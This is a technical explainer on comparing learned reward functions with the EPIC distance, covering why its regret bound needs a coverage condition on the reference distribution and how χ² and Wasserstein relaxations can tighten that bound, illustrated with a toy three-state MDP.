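# Coverage assumptions in comparing reward functions

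## Why does comparing two reward functions need a reference distribution?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes. A programmer can write this function by hand for a board game, but nobody can for most real tasks, so researchers fit one to data such as expert demonstrations or people's choices between two clips of behaviour. The fitted reward function will be somewhat wrong, and an agent that optimises it may do things its users dislike. A reward distance is meant to capture both the size of the error and this risk in a single number. To compute it, somebody has to choose the steps on which to compare the two reward functions, and the number depends on that choice.

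### States, policies and regret

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A transition (s, a, s′) consists of a state, the action taken in it and the next state. R assigns a number to each transition.

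Most of what follows needs only a toy MDP with three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in B and has three actions, "go to A", "go to B" and "go to C", which always succeed. The user likes A best and C least, so the true reward is 2 for arriving in A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Staying in a state counts as arriving there again. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. Under "always go to A", the agent collects 2 at every step, for a return of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. "Always go to B" returns 10, and "always go to C" returns 0. No policy has a return above 20, so "always go to A" is optimal. Regret is the return lost under one reward function by following a policy chosen for another. If a bad reward led the agent to settle in C, the regret under the true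 reward would be about 20.

Each policy also produces its own distribution over transitions, called the induced distribution. Under "always go to A", the first transition is always (B, go to A, A), and every later one is (A, go to A, A). Averaging over time steps with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ gives the occupancy measure, which here puts 0.1 on the first transition and 0.9 on the second. The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) writes the return as a dot product between a vector of rewards and a vector of unnormalised occupancies. So a policy's return depends on the reward only at the transitions that policy makes.

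### Comparing rewards instead of policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, think the rollout method is a poor way to test a learned reward. The method is to train a policy on the reward and watch what the policy does. This requires a full training run for every reward. If the policy does badly, the rollouts don't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Worse, a policy can do well even when the reward is bad.

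Their illustration uses the states A, B and C, and the toy MDP provides numbers for it. Suppose the learned reward swaps the values of the lower two states, giving 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. An agent trained on it goes to A, as the user wants, and the regret is 0. Now suppose the agent is deployed somewhere A is closed off, so that "go to A" leaves it where it is. The best policy for the user is then to stay in B, for a return of 10. The swapped reward sends the agent to C instead, for a true return of 0. The regret is 10, the entire gap between the best and worst policies still available.

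Gleave and colleagues found the same problem in a 3 × 3 gridworld with two hand-designed rewards, Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, the two rewards share an optimal policy, so comparing rollouts would make them look equivalent. When the agent may slip sideways, the optimal policy for Cliff detours along the top row, incurring a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4.

Comparing reward functions directly can also be much faster. In the conference slides for *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues report that, for a simple control task, the rollout method took a little over four hours and their own distance took 17 seconds. A more precise estimate of their distance, with more samples and thirty random seeds instead of three, took nearly two hours, so the time saved depends on the precision needed.

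Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that measuring a learned reward's error on held-out data tests the reward only on the distribution the data came from, and that optimising the reward moves the agent off that distribution. This is a good objection to relying on held-out error, and it also applies to a distance computed on transitions from a fixed distribution.

### Changes to a reward that should not count

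The naive way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to subtract one from the other on each transition and take the root mean square of the differences. This fails because reward functions that look very different can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant and doesn't change which policies are optimal, but the naive distance between the original and scaled rewards can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, a tiny reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close together even though they order all policies in opposite ways.

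The other harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. In the discounted sum of rewards along any trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't affect that term, so the optimal policies stay the same.

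In the toy MDP, let Φ be 10 in C and 0 elsewhere. Moving from B to C now gives a reward of 9, but each further step spent in C gives −1, so the discounted total for going to C and staying there is 9 − 9 = 0, as before. A bonus of 9 for every arrival in C, with no penalty for leaving, would make C the best state to be in. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-shaped rewards to additions that do not come from a potential.

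Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent in the sense of Gleave and colleagues if, for some positive λ and some bounded Φ,

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with Φ = c / (γ − 1) in every state, so the equivalence class already includes it. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that any change outside this equivalence class may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the MDP.

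If the environment is known and will never change, far more changes to the reward are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified all of them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A new reward keeps the optimal policies of the old one exactly when there is a function Ψ on states such that the expected new reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s, and is below Ψ(s) for every other action. The swapped reward meets this condition while A is open. With Ψ set to 20 everywhere, going to A is worth 2 + 18 = 20, going to C is worth 19 and going to B is worth 18. If A closes, the swap becomes harmful. Rewards on transitions that cannot happen in the fixed environment can take any value, and those transitions may matter in the next environment.

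A distance meant to carry over to new environments should therefore be zero for scaling and shaping, and positive for the swap. Instead, the naive distance, averaged evenly over the nine possible transitions, puts the shaped reward 6.35 away from the true one and the swapped reward only 0.82 away.

### How EPIC is built

Gleave and colleagues named their distance Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step, canonicalisation, maps all rewards that differ by potential shaping to one common form:

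C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are independent draws from a distribution D_S over states, and A is a draw from a distribution D_A over actions.

Shaping that raises Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Shaping that raises Φ(s′) raises R(s, a, s′) by γ times the increase, and the term γR(s′, A, S′) falls by the same amount. The last term removes any constant shift. The result is a shaped copy of R in which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero.

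The shaped toy reward shows how the shaping cancels when D_S and D_A are uniform. Its value for the transition from B to C is 9. The average reward for leaving C is −6, the average for leaving B is 4, and the average over all states is 2/3. The canonical reward is therefore 9 − 5.4 − 4 − 0.6 = −1. The true reward is 0 on this transition, and its canonical value is also −1. The true reward and its shaped copy both have canonical values of 1, 0 and −1 for arriving in A, B and C, while the swapped reward has values of 1, −1 and 0.

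EPIC then removes differences in scale by using the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relationship. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when one quantity is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. It also equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two quantities after each is standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

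A correlation is an average, so computing one between two reward functions requires a distribution over transitions. EPIC draws transitions from a reference distribution D, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards on them. With D uniform over the nine possible transitions of the toy MDP, the true reward and its shaped copy are at distance 0. The true and swapped rewards have correlation 1/2, so their distance is 0.5. In the gridworld, the EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27.

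Because EPIC is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, a benchmark builder whose true reward is hard to query can build a single proxy within distance ε of it and compare every learned reward with the proxy. Each learned reward's distance to the true reward is then at most ε more than its distance to the proxy. Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a true reward to compare with, so distances can only show which learned rewards agree with each other.

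### What D, D_S and D_A each do

EPIC thus involves three distributions. D is over whole transitions and determines where the two canonical rewards have to agree. D_S and D_A are over single states and actions, and determine which rewards canonicalisation averages. Because S, A and S′ are drawn independently, those averages may include transitions that the training environment never allows. Gleave and colleagues count this as an advantage, since such transitions may become possible at deployment.

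The shaping cancels for any D_S and D_A, but the choice of distributions affects how far an error in one reward spreads. If the reward on one transition (x, u, x′) is off by λ, the correction that canonicalisation adds can change by up to λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x′). In the toy MDP, this is about 0.14λ with uniform distributions and approaches 1.9λ when D_S and D_A are concentrated on one state and one action, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions.

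In most of their experiments, they used D's marginal distributions over states and actions as D_S and D_A. Even then, D can differ from the distribution used inside canonicalisation, which draws independently from D_S, D_A and D_S again. Skalse and colleagues show in *STARC* that when the two match, EPIC equals half the D-weighted distance between the canonical rewards, each divided by its own D-weighted length. When they differ, the canonical rewards need not average to zero under D, and this formula can give a different value from EPIC. For example, if D contains only arrivals in A and B, in equal shares, and D_S stays uniform, the formula gives 0.38 for the true and swapped rewards, while the Pearson distance that EPIC uses gives 0. According to Skalse and colleagues, some of the theoretical results on EPIC fail when the distributions differ. EPIC's invariance to shaping and scaling still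 holds, because the proof works for any D.

The distance of zero is more troubling, because the swapped reward gets a perfect score even though it leaves the user 10 worse off once A closes. When D has no arrivals in C, the comparison uses only A and B. Both rewards are higher for A, and two points always lie on a straight line. If D contains only arrivals in B and C, the same two rewards are at distance 1, the maximum. If D contains only the transitions of the policy that always goes to A, both canonical rewards are constant and the correlation is undefined. Gleave and colleagues' slides give the rule of thumb that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. This is usually a fair guide, but in the toy MDP a narrow D can either overestimate or underestimate similarity.

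D_S can restore a little of the missing information. If D_S gives C some probability, the rewards for entering and leaving C still enter the averages that canonicalisation uses, so they affect the canonical rewards of other transitions. This doesn't help in the toy MDP, because the averages shift every transition's canonical reward by the same constant, and the correlation removes constants. Gleave and colleagues point out that if both D and D_S give a state no probability, its reward has no effect on the distance. Their regret bound therefore has a coverage condition, which requires D to give enough probability to the transitions that optimal policies make.

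## What does the coverage condition require?

The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues is for an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions, and let π₁ and π₂ be an optimal policy for each. Write D_π(t, s, a, s′) for the probability that an agent following π makes the transition (s, a, s′) at time step t. The coverage condition holds if there is a number K > 0 such that

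K · D(s, a, s′) ≥ D_π(t, s, a, s′)

for every time step t, every transition (s, a, s′) and both policies, π₁ and π₂. In plain words, neither optimal policy may, at any step, be more than K times as likely to make a transition as D is to draw it.

### The condition as a ratio

Dividing both sides by D(s, a, s′) gives an upper bound on a density ratio, D_π / D ≤ K. The smallest K that works is the coverage constant, which is the largest value of the ratio across all time steps and transitions and both policies. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as 0 and a positive number divided by 0 as infinity. With that convention, D can be zero on transitions that neither policy makes, but K is infinite if D is zero on any transition that either policy has a chance of making.

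The condition therefore requires two things. First, D must give some probability to every transition that either optimal policy can make, which is called shared support. In a finite MDP, this is enough to make K finite. Second, D must give those transitions enough probability to keep K small. The bound on regret is proportional to K times the EPIC distance, so if K is ten times larger, the distance has to be ten times smaller to give the same guarantee. Suppose D draws the transition (B, go to C, C) in the toy MDP once in a thousand samples. If either optimal policy starts by going to C, K is at least 1,000.

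K cannot be below 1, because the probabilities on each side of the ratio sum to 1. It can be well above 1 even when D closely resembles what the policy does, because the condition applies to each time step separately. "Always go to A" is certain to make one transition at the first step and another at every later one. D has to share its probability between the two, so K is at least 2. If D is the policy's own occupancy measure, which puts only 0.1 on the first transition, K is 10. (Weaker versions of the condition compare D with the occupancy measure, and would give 1 here.)

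The condition is easier to meet because it concerns single transitions, not whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with an MDP that has one state and two actions, and data from an agent that picks actions at random. Importance sampling estimates another policy's return by reweighting recorded trajectories. It multiplies together, for every step, the ratio of the action's probability under that policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. For a policy that always takes the same action, the ratio is 2 at each step, so the product over ten steps is 1,024. The ratio for single transitions stays at 2 however long the agent runs. A reward distance can use this smaller ratio because a return is a sum of rewards on single transitions.

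### Why D alone cannot settle it

The toy MDP shows how K depends on the environment. Let D be spread evenly over the six transitions that end in A or B, so that the true and swapped rewards are again at distance 0. While A is open, both optimal policies go there, K is 6, and the bound correctly gives a regret of 0. Once A closes, the policy for the swapped reward makes transitions that D does not cover, so K becomes infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret. The regret of 10 therefore does not contradict the theorem.

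K also depends on both rewards, because D must cover both the policy that is best for the user and the policy that the learned reward produces. With A closed, this D covers the policy that is best for the user, which stays in B, but not the policy that the swapped reward produces. D can also miss the policy that is best for the user. Suppose A is open, D is spread evenly over the six transitions that end in B or C, and the learned reward is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The learned reward matches the true reward on every transition that D covers, so the distance is 0. But it keeps the agent in B, which D covers, while the user would have wanted the agent to go to A, which D misses. The regret is again 10.

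Ties between policies complicate this a little. When A is closed, an agent in B can stay there by choosing either "go to B" or "go to A". Both choices are optimal under the true reward, but the D with arrivals in A and B contains only the transition for "go to B". This is harmless for the true reward because all its optimal policies have the same true return, so one can use whichever D covers best. But policies that tie under the learned reward can have very different true returns, so it matters which one the agent ends up with.

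Calculating K therefore requires more than D. It also requires the environment's dynamics, its starting states and an optimal policy for each reward, and finding those policies takes the compute-intensive training that a reward distance is supposed to make unnecessary. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that computing the optimal policies is often intractable and the deployment environment may be unknown. However, D alone does give an upper bound on K. No policy makes a transition with probability above 1, so K is at most 1 divided by the smallest probability that D gives to any transition.

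### K when D is uniform

That upper bound is lowest when D gives every triple (s, a, s′) the same probability. There are |S|²|A| triples, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so Gleave and colleagues get K ≤ |S|²|A|. A 3 × 3 gridworld in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put has 9 states and 5 actions, so K ≤ 81 × 5 = 405. This bound holds for any two rewards and any dynamics on those states and actions.

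If each action has one certain outcome, only 45 of the 405 triples can occur, one for each pair of a state and an action. Making D uniform over those 45 lowers the ceiling to 45 and makes the bound nine times tighter. The ceiling is also 45 when moves are random, as long as D picks the state and action uniformly and then draws the next state from the environment's probabilities. Those probabilities appear in the top and bottom of the ratio, so they cancel. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that excluding unlikely or impossible ones makes K smaller.

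Restricting D to possible transitions makes K smaller, but only helps if the dynamics are right. In the toy MDP, a uniform D over the nine possible transitions gives K = 9, and a uniform D over all 27 triples gives K = 27. Suppose that at deployment "go to A" lands the agent in C one time in ten. The agent should still head for A, so it will sometimes make the transition (B, go to A, C). The D over nine transitions gives this one zero probability, so K is infinite. With the D over all 27 triples, K is still at most 27.

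Ordinary behavior can reach these ceilings. An agent that walks to a goal square and stays there ends up making the same transition with probability 1, so K equals the ceiling of 405 or 45.

### Concentrability in offline reinforcement learning

The same ratio has a longer history in research on learning policies, where it is usually called concentrability. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) addresses a problem with agents that learn only from the states their current policy reaches. In one example, an agent has to walk along a line of states to a goal, and two of its three actions take it backwards. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal, which takes more than 10¹⁵ steps on average.

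Their remedy is to let the agent restart from states drawn from a distribution μ, which can be much more even than the distribution of states it would reach on its own. Their algorithm stops when no change of policy would bring an average one-step improvement of ε or more over the states that the agent visits from those restarts. With returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the final policy then falls short of the optimal one by at most

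ε / (1 − γ)² × the largest value of d*(s) / μ(s),

where d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in state s. Kakade and Langford describe the ratio as a measure of mismatch. If μ gives little probability to a state that the optimal policy visits often, the agent can have a lot left to gain there while the average improvement looks small. They suggest using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go when choosing μ.

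*Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) starts from a different problem. Existing guarantees for approximate methods depended on the largest error in any state, but methods such as linear regression minimise an average squared error, so Munos derived bounds that use averages. *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (Szepesvari and Munos) similarly calls it unrealistic and unnecessary to require a good approximation over the whole state space. But an average is taken over a distribution, and an average error that is small under one distribution can be large under another. The ratio between the two distributions limits how much larger it can be.

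Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit Munos (2003) with the original definition of concentrability. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists Munos (2007) and Munos and Szepesvári (2008) among the works that use the largest value of the ratio, as EPIC's condition does. Some versions are less strict. For example, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári use the average squared ratio in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*.

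Chen and Jiang's definition is very close to the one in EPIC. They call a distribution over states and actions admissible if some policy produces it after some number of steps. Their constant C is the largest ratio of any admissible distribution to the data distribution. Both C and K apply at each time step, but only C covers every policy, including those nobody would want to follow.

This can make C enormous even for the best possible dataset. Chen and Jiang prove it with a tree in which each action leads down a different branch and only the leaves give rewards. With three actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their tree is ten levels deep and has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, so C is at least 59,049 however one collects the data. All the leaves give the same average reward except one, which gives slightly more, and any algorithm needs a number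 of samples that grows exponentially with the depth to find that leaf reliably. Chen and Jiang conclude that low concentrability depends on the environment as well as the data, and perhaps more on the environment.

C can be much smaller in other environments. Even with uniform data, it can be as large as the number of state-action pairs, but Chen and Jiang cite Munos (2007) for small constructed examples in which it is lower. They also consider environments where a few hidden states generate a huge variety of observations, such as a gridworld that the agent sees through camera images. In these environments, some data distribution always keeps C at or below the number of hidden states times the number of actions. For a gridworld with nine squares and five actions, this limit is 45, however many different images the camera can produce.

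### Covering every policy or only one

Recent surveys use "coverage" for the general requirement and "concentrability coefficient" for the largest ratio. They distinguish all-policy coverage, which Chen and Jiang assume, from single-policy coverage, which requires only that the data cover one policy the learner wants to match. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes all-policy coverage as often too restrictive in practice. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy.

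The two requirements can differ greatly even when there are only two actions. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a dataset that mostly contains the better action. If that action makes up 99% of the data, the constant for the policy that always takes it is about 1.01, but the all-policy constant is 100 because one possible policy always takes the worse action. It seems odd that a policy nobody should follow can weaken the guarantee so much when the data are this good.

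Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, build their theory on the single-policy constant. For a policy π, this is the smallest upper bound on the ratio of π's occupancy measure to the data distribution, over all states and actions. The constant for the optimal policy, written C*, is 1 when the data come from an expert who follows that policy, and it grows as the data include more behaviour from other policies. The all-policy constant is the maximum of the single-policy constants over all policies, and is often much larger.

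Single-policy coverage is not enough for some learners. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider a good action that always pays 1/2 and several bad ones that pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a bad action appears only once in the data and happens to pay 1, a learner that picks the highest average will choose it. They prove that this learner can do badly even when more than 90% of the data show the good action. A pessimistic learner avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty from each action's average, with larger penalties for actions that appear less often. Its expected loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C*/N), where N is the number of samples.

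An agent trained on a learned reward normally has no such penalty. It goes wherever the learned reward is highest, even where D has little coverage. EPIC's condition therefore has to include the policy optimized for the learned reward, while a pessimistic offline learner needs coverage only of the policy it is trying to match.

Covering two policies is still a much weaker requirement than covering all of them. In Chen and Jiang's tree, two paths from the root to a leaf contain at most 20 moves. If the episode ends at the leaf, a D spread evenly over those moves has a K of at most 20, compared with at least 59,049 for all policies. But building this D requires knowing the two paths. Someone who has not trained either policy has to cover every path that might be optimal, and in this tree that could be any of them. So although EPIC's formal condition is close to single-policy coverage, a person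 choosing D without knowing the optimal policies may need something close to all-policy coverage.

### The same ratio for two purposes

Both fields rely on a step that Jiang and Xie state as a short lemma. If the ratio of one distribution to another never exceeds C, then the average size of an error under the first is at most C times its average size under the second, and the same holds for squared errors. The two fields apply the lemma to different errors.

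In offline reinforcement learning, the goal is to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset. The error is in the estimates of each action's return, and the ratio limits how large that error can be on average over the states and actions the policy reaches. If the constant C is high but finite, more data can compensate. In Chen and Jiang's guarantees, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C.

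In reward comparison, the error is the gap between two reward functions after canonicalisation and rescaling, and no policy is being learned. K converts a bound on this gap under D into a bound on the transitions that the two optimal policies make. More samples from D make the estimate of the distance more precise but do not change K. If K is 405, the bound multiplies even a perfectly measured distance by 405. The only ways to improve the guarantee are to find a reward closer to the true one or to choose a better D.

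An offline learner usually has to accept the data it gets, but someone comparing reward functions can choose D, because a reward function can be evaluated on any triple. This freedom also explains the extra factor of |S| in Gleave and colleagues' ceiling. In an offline dataset, the environment generates the next states, so their probabilities cancel and the data only needs to cover states and actions. If D has to work under unknown dynamics, it must also cover every possible next state.

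## Can a weaker condition do the same work?

When the coverage condition holds, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R₁ of following π₂ instead of π₁ is at most

16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · D_EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R₁‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of R₁ under D, and D_EPIC is the EPIC distance. K often makes this bound too large to be useful. It is the largest ratio over all time steps and transitions, but the proof works without either maximum. Dropping them gives a weaker condition and a tighter bound. In continuous spaces K is often infinite, so Gleave and colleagues assume instead that rewards change gradually from one transition to the next.

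### Averaging over time steps first

Write G₁(π) and G₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The regret splits into three parts:

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) = [G₁(π₁) − G₂(π₁)] + [G₂(π₁) − G₂(π₂)] + [G₂(π₂) − G₁(π₂)].

The middle part is never positive, because π₂ is optimal for R₂. Each of the other two parts is the difference between one policy's returns under the two rewards, so it is at most the discounted sum, over time steps, of the average gap |R₁ − R₂| on that policy's transitions.

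Gleave and colleagues bound this sum one time step at a time. They replace D_π(t, s, a, s′) with K · D(s, a, s′) at each step and then add up the steps. But one can also add up the steps first. The discounted sum of the distributions D_π(t, ·) is the occupancy measure d_π divided by 1 − γ, so D only has to satisfy

K · D(s, a, s′) ≥ d_π(s, a, s′)

for both policies. The rest of the proof does not involve time steps. It canonicalises and rescales both rewards, which makes their average gap under D at most twice the EPIC distance. The regret bound therefore holds with this K. The new K is never larger than the old one, because the occupancy measure is a weighted average of the distributions at the separate time steps.

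The occupancy version of K can be far smaller than the original. Under the original condition, K is at least 2 for the two transitions of "always go to A". For the same reason, K is at least N for a deterministic path with N distinct transitions, whatever D is. If an agent walks down a corridor in 49 steps and then stays at the end, it makes 50 distinct transitions, so K is at least 50. If D is uniform over these transitions and γ is 0.9, each transition has probability 0.02 under D and an occupancy of at most 0.1, so the occupancy version of K is 5. The tenfold difference is 1 / (1 − γ), and *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* proves that a gap of this size can occur even when the agent has no choices to make.

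A better D helps the occupancy version even more. If D is an equal mixture of the two policies' occupancy measures, each measure is at most twice D, so K ≤ 2 however long the paths are. With the same D, the original condition would need a K above 3,000 for two such corridors that share no transitions, because the agent makes the last transition before the end of a corridor with certainty at step 49, but that transition has a probability of only about 0.0003 under D. The discount factor shrinks the reward at that step to 0.6% of its value, so an error there hardly affects the return.

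*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares several such constants for algorithms that learn policies. It ranks one constant above another if the first is finite whenever the second is. The constant based on the optimal policy's occupancy measure ranks highest. Some data distribution always makes this constant finite, such as the optimal policy's own occupancy measure. For a reward comparison, the equal mixture is the corresponding choice, but building it still requires both optimal policies.

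### Replacing the largest ratio with an average

The occupancy version of K still depends on a single worst transition. Suppose a policy makes some transition 0.1% of the time, and the transition's probability under D is 0.001%. The ratio is 100, so K is at least 100, even if D matches the policy almost perfectly everywhere else.

The χ² divergence averages the squared ratio instead:

χ² = E_D[(d_π/D − 1)²] = (sum of d_π²/D over all transitions) − 1.

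It is 0 when the policy's occupancy measure equals D. The rare transition adds only 0.001² / 0.00001 = 0.1 to it.

To get a regret bound from χ², let Z₁ and Z₂ be the canonical rewards C(R₁) and C(R₂), each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under D. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged and divides the regret under R₁ by σ₁, the standard deviation of C(R₁) under D. Under D, the difference f = Z₁ − Z₂ has mean 0 and root mean square 2 · D_EPIC.

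Splitting the regret as before, but with Z₁ and Z₂ as the rewards, gives

regret / σ₁ ≤ (E_{d₁}[f] − E_{d₂}[f]) / (1 − γ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the occupancy measures of π₁ and π₂. For either policy, as long as D covers everything it does,

E_d[f] = E_D[(d/D) · f] = E_D[(d/D − 1) · f].

The second step is allowed because f averages to zero under D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so E_d[f] is at most √χ² · 2 · D_EPIC. The same limit holds for −E_d[f]. Adding the two policies' terms gives

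regret ≤ 2σ₁ · D_EPIC · (√χ²₁ + √χ²₂) / (1 − γ).

χ² also equals the average of d/D under the policy, minus 1, so it is at most K − 1. The bound is therefore at most 4σ₁ · √(K − 1) · D_EPIC / (1 − γ), which grows only as the square root of K. Gleave and colleagues lose the square root because they replace the root-mean-square gap, which EPIC measures, with the mean absolute gap before multiplying by K. The χ² derivation also works when D differs from the distribution used in canonicalisation, because it standardises the rewards under D.

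In the toy MDP with A closed and D uniform over the nine transitions, the true and swapped rewards are at distance 0.5 and the regret is 10. The original bound is about 930 and the χ² bound about 44. Most of the improvement comes from the constants. The original proof allows for canonicalisation making a reward up to four times as large, and using σ₁ directly reduces the bound by a factor of about 6. Averaging the ratio reduces it by another factor of 3.4. Both bounds are still useless here because regret cannot exceed 10. With the same policies and D, the χ² bound would drop below 10 at a distance of about 0.11, and the original bound at about 0.005.

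The square root matters more when coverage is poor. In an example with one state and three actions, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the learned rewards are 1, 0 and 2. D gives the third action probability δ and splits the rest equally between the other two. In units of 1 / (1 − γ), the regret is 1 for every δ. As δ falls from 1/3 to 0.01, the χ² bound rises from about 1.9 to 2.1, while the original bound rises from about 20 to 219. The χ² bound changes little because the distance shrinks in proportion to √δ while the larger √χ² grows in proportion to 1/√δ, so their product stays near 2. Since the regret doesn't shrink with the distance, no bound proportional to the distance could use a smaller power of K than the square root.

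Offline reinforcement learning has made the same substitution. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) notes that the root of the average squared ratio, which equals √(1 + χ²), can take the place of the largest ratio in one of its guarantees. (χ² can also serve as a training penalty that keeps a policy close to D.)

Not every relaxation from that field carries over. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a "clipped" coefficient, which caps the policy's occupancy at 1/S before dividing by the data distribution, where S is the number of states. This coefficient can be as low as 1/S and sometimes improves the statistical guarantees, but it can fail to bound the difference between two rewards. If two rewards for the toy MDP differ by 1 on the transition that stays in A and are equal everywhere else, their average gap is 1/9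 under uniform D and 0.9 under the policy "always go to A", which is 8.1 times larger. The clipped coefficient is 3, so multiplying the gap under D by it would understate the gap under the policy.

The χ² bound still requires shared support. If D gives zero probability to any transition that one of the policies makes, χ² is infinite, just like K.

### When the policy visits a set of probability zero

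In continuous spaces, K and χ² are often infinite. Suppose an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1, and its optimal policy is to go to 0.5 and stay there. For simplicity, each transition is represented by a single position. If D is uniform over the line, the probability of drawing exactly 0.5 is zero, so K and χ² are both infinite. Changing the reward only at 0.5, by any amount, leaves the EPIC distance the same but can make the regret arbitrarily large.

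*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that there is a single reference distribution against which every deterministic policy's occupancy measure has a density below some fixed constant. Noise in the environment can make this true by spreading out the states the agent visits. The assumption is false if the agent can stop and stay at any point it chooses, because the reference distribution would have to give at least some fixed positive probability to each of infinitely many stopping points.

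Gleave and colleagues instead assume that the rewards are Lipschitz. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. This rules out isolated spikes, so a small average gap between the rewards near 0.5 limits the gap at 0.5.

A relaxed version of the Wasserstein distance measures how near D comes to covering a policy. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between distributions μ and ν is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn μ into ν. The relaxed version, W_α(μ, ν), still moves all of μ, but each point may receive up to α times its probability under ν, where α is at least 1. If μ is never more than α times ν, nothing has to move and W_α is 0. Otherwise W_α is positive, and equals the smallest average distance, taken over all of μ, that probability must move to meet this limit.

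This means D can be much broader than the policy's distribution without penalty, provided α is large enough. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues wanted the same asymmetry for image classifiers that have to work on a new population (*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, 2019). Suppose half the training images show dogs and half show cats, but only a quarter of the new images show dogs. A method that forces the classifier's internal representations of the two sets to have identical distributions can be at most 75% accurate on the new images. Allowing a density ratio of up to 1.5 makes perfect accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it.

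Lemma A.14 of Gleave and colleagues turns W_α into a bound on errors. For any L-Lipschitz function f,

E_μ|f| ≤ α · E_ν|f| + L · W_α(μ, ν).

In the proof, whenever some probability moves from x to y, |f(x)| is at most |f(y)| plus L times the distance from x to y. Averaging over all the moves gives the two terms, because no point y receives more than α times its probability under ν.

For the agent that stays at 0.5, the plan with the smallest average distance spreads the agent's probability evenly over an interval of width 1/α around 0.5. That distance is 1/(4α), so W_α is 0.25 for α = 1 and 0.025 for α = 10. Suppose f is 2-Lipschitz and has an average size of 0.005 under D. With α = 10, the lemma limits |f(0.5)| to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. With α = 1 or α = 100, the limit is about 0.5, so the choice of α matters. No limit below 0.1 is possible, because a tent-shaped f with a peak of 0.1 at 0.5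 and slopes of 2 has an average of exactly 0.005.

### The regret bound for Lipschitz rewards

Applying the lemma to both optimal policies at every time step leads to Theorem A.16:

regret ≤ 16‖R₁‖₂ · (α · D_EPIC / (1 − γ) + L · Σ γᵗ B_α(t)).

B_α(t) is the larger of the two policies' relaxed Wasserstein distances from D at time t. α plays the same role as K, but the person computing the bound can choose it freely, and the second term adds a penalty for whatever D fails to cover.

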